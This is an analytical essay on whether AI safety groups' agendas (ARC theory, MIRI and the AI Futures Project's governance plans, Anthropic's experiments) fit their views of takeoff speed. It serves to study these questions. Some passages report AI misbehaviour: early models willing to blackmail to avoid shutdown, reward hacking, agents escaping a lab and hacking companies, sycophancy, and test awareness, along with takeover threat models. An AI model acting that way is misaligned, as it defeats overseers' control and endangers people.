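Christiano spent only part of this period on this research. ARC also housed the group that became METR, which worked separately from the theorists. Christiano then worked at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under two administrations. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, his work there included evaluating leading models for abilities that matter to national security.

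In September 2026 he joined the foundation's board and its safety and security committee. He remained a senior adviser to the government but, because of the board seat, agreed to withdraw from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

Most of this fits his view in 2021 that the field needed both theory and applied work. The order of his work is harder to defend. Theory takes years to produce results, so it should have been most valuable when the most time remained, yet he did other work for some of those years and returned to theory when he thought time was short. The best reply is that he came back to a more promising programme. According to Neyman, ARC's theoretical progress in 2025 was its fastest since 2022, largely because of the new aim.

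### Why he went back

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced that he was ARC's executive director again and would focus mainly on its research for the next six months. He would still spend some of his time advising governments and AI developers, and might do more of that later. He acknowledged that there were many urgent things to do in alignment and tried to explain why he was passing them up.

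He guesses that existing methods have a 20 to 30 percent chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. These methods mostly try to influence what models learn from training, stop them from doing harm, or detect misalignment. He thinks this is good work and that many people should do it, but that much of it could fail together. For example, if capable models always learn to do whatever gets them through training, adjusting the details of training won't help, however many people work on it.

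The usual response is that evidence of danger would give researchers time to find something better. Christiano expects it to give them months or years, and thinks a four-year delay in uncontrollable AI is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence. People would spend much of the extra time dealing with emergencies. AI systems would speed up a lot of work, but their conceptual research might remain "slop" that only looks good in the short term. He concludes that researchers should do some of the thinking beforehand.

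He also no longer expects failures to teach people much about how to fix them. He writes that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government. This weakens a gradualist's main reason for preferring experiments. He can still believe, as he told Alfour, that researchers can study most failures in advance, since seeing a failure clearly doesn't mean knowing how to fix it.

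His estimate of ARC's own chances is low. He gives it about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He is confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network. Overall he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its size, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. One set of invented figures that would produce this is a 10 percent chance of success, a halving of the risk if ARC succeeds, and 40 percent of the credit going to the work it does now:

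0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02.

His odds were higher in 2021, but they were for a method that looked sound on paper. The 10 percent is for a method that works on real models in time, so the drop doesn't measure how much confidence he has lost.

### The reader who found two sections hard to reconcile

Christiano wrote in one section of the announcement that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and in a later one that existing methods had only a 20 to 30 percent chance of breaking down. One reader could not reconcile the two, objecting that methods which already fail on current systems can't be said to scale to superhuman ones.

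Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Current models misbehave, but he doesn't think they will take over, and developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. The reader accepted the clarification but remained very doubtful that any technique in use could scale much further.

The reply includes an important concession. Christiano thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle and that people will lose control anyway because developers apply them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. His overall estimate of takeover is also about 20 to 30 percent, which another reader thought was too low to fit. It does fit with suitable numbers. Suppose existing methods break down in 25 percent of cases, half of those cases end in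 takeover, and so do one sixth of the others. The total is then

0.25 × 1/2 + 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.25.

Half of the risk in this example comes from cases in which nobody needed a new theory. Christiano says that technical people should work on reducing that kind of risk by default, so he needs a particular reason to do something else. His reason is that ARC's approach is, in his view, the most promising single backup plan and that the safety community undervalues it. He also says that the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding of current methods, with a little for the best prospects of a fundamentally new method.

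### His view of speed in 2026

Christiano may no longer expect a slow takeoff. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI might be able to fully automate AI research in several months to several years. The automated researchers could then improve their own successors. If that feedback is strong enough, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

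That would be a fast takeoff. He says only that it might happen and that the evidence is very uncertain, and he gives no probability to compare with the 25 percent he gave in 2021. He also still expects continuity, since he suspects AI will change less between now and broadly superhuman systems than it did over the past ten years. His 2021 estimate of one to five years overlaps with what he says now, so his view of takeoff may have changed less than it seems.

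His timelines have changed a great deal. In 2021 he thought transformative AI was unlikely within ten years. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, though he warned that these numbers don't come from a precise model. If his 20 to 30 percent for takeover covers roughly the same thing, half to three quarters of that risk falls within three years, and ARC would have to succeed very quickly to affect most of it.

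### Short timelines and AI that can do mathematics

Shorter timelines weaken the case for theory more than a faster takeoff does. Christiano's timelines in 2021 probably left room for slow theoretical work. He is now relying on methods that don't yet work on a network with a few hundred weights to work on enormous ones, possibly within a few years. Experiments on current models can at least help with the next generation, even if they lead to nothing more general.

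AI that can do mathematics could make up for some of the lost time. Christiano says that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and he is hiring someone to speed this up. ARC's current problems suit AI much better than ELK did. A human or AI mathematician can look for an estimator that beats sampling on one kind of network, and anyone can then run the estimator and measure its error. Work on ELK depended on judging whether failure stories were plausible, and it would have been hard to check whether an AI had judged them well.

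Mathematical AI might help theory more than experiments, because checking a proof takes much less computing power than running an experiment on a large model. But ARC most lacks a formal definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, a settled way to describe structure, and a statement of anomaly detection precise enough to prove, and mathematical AI would help least with these. If AI systems' conceptual work is as poor as Christiano fears, they may solve many problems about random networks without providing any of these.

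The same systems would also speed up the development of more powerful AI. If theorists work five times as fast but have two years left instead of ten, they get as much done as before. AI mathematicians therefore strengthen the case for theory only if they speed up theory by a larger factor than they shorten the time available. Nobody has shown that they do, although this is more plausible for ARC's present work than it would have been for ELK.

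### The case in late 2026

Christiano's later conduct doesn't count heavily against his reasons. He has done both theory and applied work, and ARC is still looking for a method that would work even if training naturally produced models that cheat. His stated reasons reconcile a slow-takeoff view with worst-case theory, and the combination is even less odd now that he stresses the possibility of a very rapid takeoff. His timelines are still in tension with an agenda that may need many years, but he explicitly accepts the agenda as a gamble, with odds of about ten to one against it.

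Others can check whether this gamble is working, which was much less true in 2021. Christiano says that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability it will find out within 6 to 12 months, which means by about August 2027. If ARC still cannot explain a tiny trained network by then and he carries on for the same reasons, this verdict should change.

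## Expecting a fast takeoff and working on governance: MIRI and the AI Futures Project

MIRI and the AI Futures Project expect AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, yet they spend most of their effort trying to influence governments, which usually take years to act and often wait until people have been hurt. This apparent mismatch is the reverse of Christiano's, who expected takeoff to last years but chose work that seems better suited to a sudden jump.

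### Why governance looks too slow

In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira interviewed Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk that the US government commissioned. Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the American and Chinese presidents to deal with each other directly only after a deadly AI incident, and gave the example of a month-long blackout that affects 93 million people and kills two million. Even then, he said, the United States would have no technology for confirming that China had stopped.

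Domestic law may not be much quicker. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the 2026 elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But the president opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin considers that pretty hard at today's level of concern.

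If takeoff lasts only a month, there may be no disaster that people survive and can respond to with legislation. Someone who expects a takeoff that fast would seem to have more useful work to do than drafting treaties.

### How MIRI came to work on policy

Yudkowsky founded what is now MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a group of engineering-heavy projects. For much of this time MIRI fitted the usual pattern, since it expected a fast takeoff and tried to work out the theory beforehand.

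In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky thought the research was producing results, but too slowly for the time they expected to have. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, arguing with other researchers and publishing its background views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he could see no way out through hard work alone.

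MIRI's earlier plan had also required somebody to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. MIRI hoped that a careful developer would align a limited AI and use it to end the danger, for instance by restricting access to powerful computers. It preferred this to an international agreement because the obstacles to one were obvious. The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) explains that MIRI changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, described a US Senate forum that opened with Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, asking the guests for their probability of doom.

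The January 2024 strategy therefore put policy and communications ahead of research. Its policy objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Bourgon wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said the halt should last "a very long time", and in May MIRI (2024) announced that its communications would aim to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

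Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the strategy, writing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage beyond the short term. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from substantial regulation within one to three years. She has largely been right about regulation in the United States so far, as Wiblin is still looking for measures that could survive a veto.

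### The Off Switch and the Halt

In 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a research agenda based on four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. In the team's preferred scenario, countries build an Off Switch, which is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development on demand. They then use it to impose a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to continue. The team thinks that might take decades.

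Under a US National Project, the US government would race to build advanced AI and then control its development everywhere. Under Light-Touch, private companies would continue much as they do now. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries would hold one another back by threatening to interfere with rival AI projects. The team rated the dangers of each scenario as follows, where "bad lock-in" means harmful arrangements that nobody can later undo.

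| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the team's own judgement, and the top row seems to assume that a Halt succeeds. The team prefers a Halt but lists "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. A failed attempt could lead to one of the scenarios in the other rows.

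In MIRI's January 2024 strategy, the Off Switch was a fallback in case governments were not yet willing to impose a moratorium. By 2025 it had become the first stage of the plan. The team argues that even people who doubt that alignment is hard should want an Off Switch, because its monitoring would also help against terrorism and other threats.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book's website included a draft treaty, which MIRI's governance team later developed into a draft international agreement. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) was forecasting a 2026 budget of about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, a category that now includes most of its governance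 work. MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

MIRI has since become, if anything, more insistent, and its website now calls stopping all AI development until someone solves alignment "the only reasonable response". In a more recent statement, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf, Aaron Scher notes that policymakers have only recently learned of the danger. Soares told an interviewer that he puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 50 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026). He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems while research continues on specialised ones, such as AI for cancer research.

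### The argument for stopping first

MIRI's case for this agenda depends on three premises:

1. Companies will be able to build AI much smarter than people before anyone knows how to align it.
2. AI will pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to step in on the way.
3. If an AI that far beyond people is misaligned, nobody will get a second try.

If all three are true, development has to stop before AI reaches about human level. MIRI looks to governments to stop it, because companies are racing one another and MIRI no longer expects an aligned AI to do so.

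The best recent statement of MIRI's view on the second premise is *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). It says that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, though it doesn't specify how many months "quickly" means. Its main evidence is that computers have spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals. In Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. *The Problem* also gives a physical reason. The birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

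Neither point is strong evidence for a jump. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won, which isn't possible in most science or politics. The chips do suggest that AI won't stop at human level, but Christiano agrees that there is probably no strong barrier at that level and still expects takeoff to take years.

Soares defends the third premise in *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame. He says today's AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Scientists normally learn from their mistakes, but nobody could learn from the first attempt that succeeded. He compares AI companies' safety teams to alchemists who fit extractor fans in the laboratory, which helps with the fumes but doesn't make the potion of immortality work.

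### Acting before takeoff

On this argument, governments should act before takeoff, so it doesn't matter how slowly treaties are negotiated during takeoff. But governments still have to act in time, and usually without the kind of disaster that normally prompts them to.

The Off Switch is meant to shorten the delay. Suppose it takes three years to build a system for monitoring chips and pass the necessary laws, and two months for alarmed leaders to decide to use them. Governments that have prepared nothing need a clear alarm 38 months before it is too late, while governments with an Off Switch need only two months' warning. An Off Switch would therefore be enough if takeoff lasted a year and its first half looked frightening, but useless if takeoff lasted a month, as Yudkowsky thinks it might. Waiting until takeoff begins to use the Off Switch suits a slower takeoff than MIRI's leaders expect.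 On their view, governments need to build the Off Switch and start the Halt before takeoff.

Soares doesn't think there are decades to negotiate, but he points out that international agreements often come quickly in a crisis. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. He wants the United States and China to treat those chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thinks an agreement between those two countries would be enough to prevent any company or other country from reaching superintelligence on its own.

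His answer requires a crisis before takeoff, and several smaller ones occurred in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that got loose from OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. The campaigner Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that on 8 September a British MP introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced similar legislation in the United States. Neither proposal has become law. Still, visible failures by weaker systems help MIRI's policy work more than the sudden, silent failure that Yudkowsky has often described, and one would expect more of them in a slow takeoff.

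Some people who are much less sure of the danger also want governments to prepare early. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues doubt whether deliberately slowing AI would do more good than harm. But they think their preferred way of slowing it will be impossible unless the United States prepares now, and their recommendations include faster work on technology for verifying agreements. This is a good argument for building at least part of an Off Switch, but not for using it.

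### "Back off and augment"

Yudkowsky stated his position most clearly when he objected to Kosoy calling him a "Poet", someone who would rather solve alignment on paper than by experiment. He doesn't think researchers will solve it on paper, or by adjusting systems weak enough to be harmless and hoping that their good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He wants humanity to "back off and augment", that is, to stop developing AI and make people more intelligent before anyone tries again.

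Yudkowsky said he wants a global shutdown because guessing the solution to alignment would be impossibly hard, even with some safe attempts on weaker systems. So he is not asking for a Halt to give today's theorists more time. Kosoy asked how augmented people would solve the problem, if not by clever theory or safe small experiments. Yudkowsky answered that they could do it however they liked, once they had got past "expecting things to work that sometimes don't work". He apparently thinks present researchers lack the judgement to tell a sound idea from one that only looks sound.

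One reader replied that this resembled OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do alignment research, only worse. Another pointed out that people probably have decent values and would need more intelligence, while AI systems may get the intelligence but need the values. That seems right, although it assumes that people stay decent as they become much smarter. As another commenter said, anyone afraid of machines smarter than people should also be nervous about people with an IQ of 300 and ordinary human drives.

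Augmentation also makes the political task much harder, because the Halt has to last until it works. Commenters on the 2024 strategy disagreed about how long that would be. One thought selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades to generations, and another claimed that scientists already know enough genetic variants to add about 30 IQ points to an embryo, though probably much less to an adult. Even the optimist's embryos have to grow up. If developing the method takes 10 years and the children need another 25 to become researchers, the Halt must survive for 35 years. With a 2 percent chance of collapse each year, the chance that it lasts that long is

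0.98^35 ≈ 0.49.

A commenter asked why MIRI wasn't investing heavily in augmentation if its leaders considered it so important. Another asked whether MIRI would help with exploratory work, and was told that MIRI would probably do better to encourage others than to do the work itself. That is reasonable for a small institute, but it leaves the last stage of Yudkowsky's plan to people who may never carry it out.

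### Could ten years of theory be enough?

Some of MIRI's most sympathetic readers rejected its pessimism about research. One commenter on the 2024 strategy thought it possible that people would solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, without any augmentation. The commenter argued that only about 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Progress can look impossible until someone drops a wrong concept, the commenter wrote, citing the late nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. Even Lorentz and Poincaré, who had many of the key ideas of special relativity, never fully gave up that assumption.

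The history shows that a stuck field can suddenly make progress, but it doesn't show that alignment will. Physicists also had experiments that kept failing to find the ether, and Yudkowsky objects that there is no safe way to run equivalent experiments on a superintelligence. But the commenter is surely right that the failures of so few people are weak evidence. Christiano goes further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, saying that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

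The dispute is narrower than it sounds. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI and a mean of 14.6. An optimist who needs ten years of theory would finish a year after the median date but before the mean. Anyone who expects to succeed in seven years would finish before both, although three years have now passed since the poll.

Around 2011, Wei Dai was already arguing for enhancing humans before building AI. His main disagreement with MIRI was that he thought it was overconfident about solving both AI and alignment quickly. By 2024 he thought MIRI was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment would be. He also worried that if alignment research appeared to make progress, whether real or not, MIRI would lose its credibility, and so might everyone else who had called for a pause.

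A member of MIRI's staff replied that the institute should lose credibility if its predictions turned out wrong, and that it would treat major progress on alignment as a reason to be less confident about a shutdown. He also thought policymakers didn't need to accept all of MIRI's view. They can see that nobody has solved alignment and that experts disagree about how to solve it, which is easier to check than a claim that a solution is generations away.

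### Is a ban any likelier?

Christiano considers "Don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy problem because it requires a kind of cooperation between countries that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much weaker. But he thinks governments are much more likely to adopt a policy such as restricting powerful computers than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's overall chances of survival would imply.

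Christiano made this point in 2022, when Yudkowsky still hoped an AI developer would gain overwhelming power and use it to impose such restrictions. Christiano objected that this power would also let the developer dictate a new world order, and that governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He wrote that preferring this approach to ordinary political influence required extreme confidence about details of government that Yudkowsky did not seem to know well. MIRI gave up that preference the following year, for its own reasons.

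The two men's figures need not conflict, because surviving takes more than a ban. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments impose a Halt in time, a 49 percent chance that it then lasts long enough and a 50 percent chance that the extra time leads to a solution. The chance of surviving this way is

0.10 × 0.49 × 0.50 ≈ 0.025.

Someone could therefore think a ban is four times as likely as survival. The same calculation is awkward for MIRI because its plan has several unlikely steps, and Christiano warns pessimists about such plans. But MIRI admits that the odds are poor, and it doesn't assume that governments will cooperate just because it needs them to.

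Christiano has since moved closer to MIRI's policy, but not to its view of alignment. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. This is a large part of the case for an Off Switch, though Christiano has long expected a slower takeoff than MIRI does.

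### Whether speed or difficulty matters more

Alignment research finishes in time if

T ≤ L + d,

where T is the number of years it needs, L is the number of years until takeoff and d is the length of takeoff. This is generous to a slow takeoff, since it counts every year of one as usable. Take L to be nine years, as in the MIRI poll, and compare a takeoff of one month with one of four years. If alignment needs ten years, takeoff speed decides the matter, because the researchers have about 9.1 years in one case and 13 in the other. If it needs 50 years, they fail in both.

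Yudkowsky falls well within the second case. He has written that he no longer believes this civilisation would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. On that view, a takeoff lasting four years, or even ten, would be too short, and he would still want development to stop. For him, the difficulty of alignment is almost enough reason by itself. The MIRI staff member who answered Wei Dai likewise said he would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if he didn't believe that alignment would come too late.

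Takeoff speed mattered more in Soares's 2022 account, which described alignment as a fairly normal scientific problem, no harder in kind than others people have solved. The added difficulty was that researchers would probably have to master general intelligence before they had worked with it for long, because they might accidentally kill everyone within a few years of building it. A slower takeoff with several recoverable failures would weaken that argument considerably. By January 2024, however, MIRI reported that Soares shared Yudkowsky's view that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence.

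A person can also support a milder version of the same policy without accepting either premise. Wei Dai put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50 percent, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeded at about the same. He counts losing most of the future's value as doom, even if people survive. Together, these estimates give a total of about 75 percent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), which he thought more than enough to justify something like a pause.

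Putting nearly everything into stopping AI development does seem to depend on MIRI's premise that alignment is very difficult. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's argument against urging companies and countries to stop unilaterally while raising the alarm. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants AI companies to keep people who care about alignment in case it doesn't. According to the summary, telling those people to quit makes sense only under certain assumptions, such as that alignment is very unlikely to succeed without a pause. Mowshowitz disagrees and thinks people need an extremely good reason to go on building something that might kill everyone. But Alexander's argument does explain why MIRI devotes so little to a fallback, since a fallback has little chance of working if alignment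 during a race is almost hopeless.

### The AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI before leading the AI Futures Project. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group well known, AI systems surpass the best human programmers early in 2027, take over AI research and reach superintelligence by about the end of that year. This is a fast takeoff, although it has several recognisable stages. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought the AI race would lead to either extinction or a permanent concentration of power.

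In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its recommendations in *AI 2040*, which describes a "Plan A" for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". This presumably means that each country could destroy the others' AI chips if they broke the agreement. The arrangement resembles the Threat of Sabotage scenario, which MIRI's team rated high for the risk of war, but in Plan A the threat supports an agreement instead of replacing one.

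According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* (2026), a Japanese trade press report, companies fully automate AI research and superintelligence arrives as early as 2030 if nobody intervenes. Under the alternative, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models while existing ones stay in use. From 2030 to 2035, they limit AI to the level of top human experts and deploy it in stages. Researchers spend the next four years learning to train honest and altruistic AI and verify that they have succeeded, and the limits loosen from 2040.

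Like MIRI, Kokotajlo and his colleagues want the agreement before takeoff, but their plan also changes the speed of takeoff. In their scenario, AI does about 85 percent of all work by 2035 and the economy grows by about 100 percent a year. If growth on the way there were 10, 20, 40 and 70 percent in successive years, output would multiply by about 3.1 over those four years, before the first year in which it doubled. That would be a slow takeoff on Christiano's definition, brought about by treaty. The group expects a fast takeoff if governments do nothing, and its policy work is an attempt to prevent one.

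Their reasons differ from Yudkowsky's because they are more hopeful about solving alignment. ITmedia reports that they put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 30 percent, and they hope to solve alignment in about a decade with ordinary people and capable AI. If Yudkowsky is right that 30 to 50 years of work would not be enough, Plan A would only postpone the catastrophe. They also worry about dangers that would remain if alignment succeeded, including dictatorship, rule by a few company heads, and war between countries that fear falling behind.

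The objection that governments act too slowly applies to the AI Futures Project, whose plan needs the United States and China to agree by 2029. The Harris brothers expect no such deal until after a deadly incident. A detailed forecast may be one of the few ways to alarm officials before anything goes badly wrong, which could explain why a forecasting group moved into policy. But a forecast is a weak substitute for an actual incident, and the plan would be too late if superintelligence arrived in 2028.

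### Verdicts

MIRI's agenda does not contradict its view of takeoff. Yudkowsky's support for the agenda hardly depends on that view. If his probability of a fast takeoff fell from 90 to 10 percent, he would still think alignment too hard for present-day people and would still want to halt AI development. For MIRI staff with more moderate views of the difficulty, the case for the agenda does depend on takeoff speed, but they work on governance because they think the halt must come first. MIRI's decision to move its money and staff into policy after it lost faith in its own research fits this reasoning. The plan is still a long shot, because governments would have to maintain the halt for decades.

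The AI Futures Project's agenda depends much more on takeoff speed. If takeoff were going to last ten years anyway, Plan A would mostly buy time the world already had, though the worries about war and concentrated power would remain. The project says it wants governments to slow a takeoff that would otherwise be too fast to govern, which reconciles its agenda with its view of takeoff speed. It has been working on this plan in public for only a few months, so its later conduct can't yet serve as evidence either way.

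## Expecting a fast takeoff and experimenting on present models

Experiments on present models look like the wrong work for someone who expects a sudden jump in ability, and Yudkowsky rejects them. Yet alignment teams at AI companies run many of them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's training to improve its behaviour. It lists "things are generally smooth" among the assumptions behind this work.

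A researcher who expected a fast takeoff would need a good reason to experiment on present models, but clear examples of researchers who do both are hard to find. The most promising candidates are Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who each lead an alignment team there.

### Faster progress or a fast takeoff?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer of 2026. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, is already "starting to happen", though people are still involved. Both are claims that progress is accelerating, and neither includes an estimate of how long takeoff will last.

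Progress can accelerate even during a long takeoff. Suppose AI ability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 90 percent as long as the one before. Five doublings then take about 49 months. If each later doubling instead takes a fifth as long as the one before, all five take about 15 months, and the last four happen within about three. Progress accelerates in both cases, but only the second looks much like a fast takeoff. Someone who has noticed that progress is speeding up still has to estimate how strongly each improvement speeds up the next.

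Leike wrote *Alignment is not solved* after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In it, he says that recursive self-improvement "has begun" and warns that AI might start to improve much faster, leaving little time to work out how to align superintelligence. But he expects AI systems to become able to do alignment research through many small improvements to existing models, a transition that "looks pretty continuous".

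Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, explains his experimental work in detail but doesn't say how fast he expects takeoff to be, so he doesn't pass the first step of the test. His reasons for experimenting are still relevant because he says more than Leike or Amodei about how experiments on present models could help with problems those models don't yet have.

### Two kinds of experiment

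Leike's best overall measure of alignment is automated auditing. Researchers give an AI agent a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The agent tries to make the model under test misbehave, and another model judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released that May, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, was better still.

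The auditing also helped Anthropic fix particular faults. Most of the early models in Leike's account were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. His colleagues wrote some training examples and practice scenarios, as well as data for the model that scores answers. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero.

Leike concludes that the newer models' ability to recognise tests explains only a small part of their improvement. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. When it removed the data, the resulting model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike's conclusion seems fair for Anthropic's models, although the company was evaluating its own work.

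These results can carry over to stronger systems only if people can still read and understand what a model does, as Leike acknowledges. He describes present work as alignment "on easy mode". Once models act in ways people can't follow, he expects the work to feel like improving the score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

Hubinger works with model organisms, which Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* says are named after the fruit flies and other convenient species that biologists study. Researchers deliberately produce a misaligned model, so they know what is wrong with it and can test whether a method detects or fixes the problem. In one experiment Hubinger describes, he and his colleagues trained a model on invented documents listing the habits of a "reward model sycophant", an AI that panders to whatever scores its answers. They then trained the model to show only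 some of those habits, and it picked up the others as well.

Hubinger hopes the same trick will work with good habits. Developers could teach a model everything about how an aligned AI behaves and train it on the parts that people can check, and the model would pick up the rest without being trained on it. This would help with a much stronger system only if habits still spread from what people can check to what they can't. No one will be able to confirm that directly in such a system, so he wants to test training methods carefully on model organisms first.

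He thinks researchers have encountered only the easy versions of the hard problems. In early 2024 he gave a 20 to 25 percent chance that training AI on long tasks in the real world would be catastrophic, because a task such as running a business rewards a model for gathering money and influence. This was the largest of the three risks he listed, and it still worries him most. Companies have done little of this training so far, but he thinks researchers can probably already study the problem in model organisms. Studying it early would be very useful in a fast takeoff, when there might be no time to study it after it arose naturally.

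### Why experiment when time is short

One reason to experiment is that theory may take too long. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei calling current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. If takeoff starts in two years, a six-month experiment can contribute more than a theory that takes ten years. But this argument is about timelines, and on its own it would justify any quick project. The experimenter also has to show that her results will still apply to the systems that matter.

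Hubinger gives a better reason, which is that even when model organisms offer no direct lesson about a cure, they provide evidence that the hard problems are real. He says the rest of the world needs to see this evidence before it will invest heavily in solving them. The same evidence might persuade governments or companies to slow down. This reason is stronger if takeoff is fast, because the laboratory may then be the only place where anyone sees the problem in time. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems would misbehave in public for years and provide the same evidence. The reason doesn't justify experiments that merely make a product more polite, since those would persuade nobody. But as Alfour warned Christiano, companies may dismiss a laboratory result.

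### Carlsmith's conditions for automated research

Leike and Hubinger also hope that AI systems will do much of the remaining alignment research. If takeoff lasts only months, people won't have time for years of further research, but AI systems that work much faster might be able to do it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI and another in which it speeds up safety work. He thinks the scariest scenarios are those in which the capability loop takes off. If safety work still depends on slow, scarce people when that happens, he expects disaster unless the problem turns out to be small or developers hold back a great deal.

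Carlsmith's goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could do the latter unaided could also build this AI. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build this AI and have it help them align a superintelligence. Carlsmith used to ask how hard alignment would be for people working alone, but now thinks that was the wrong question.

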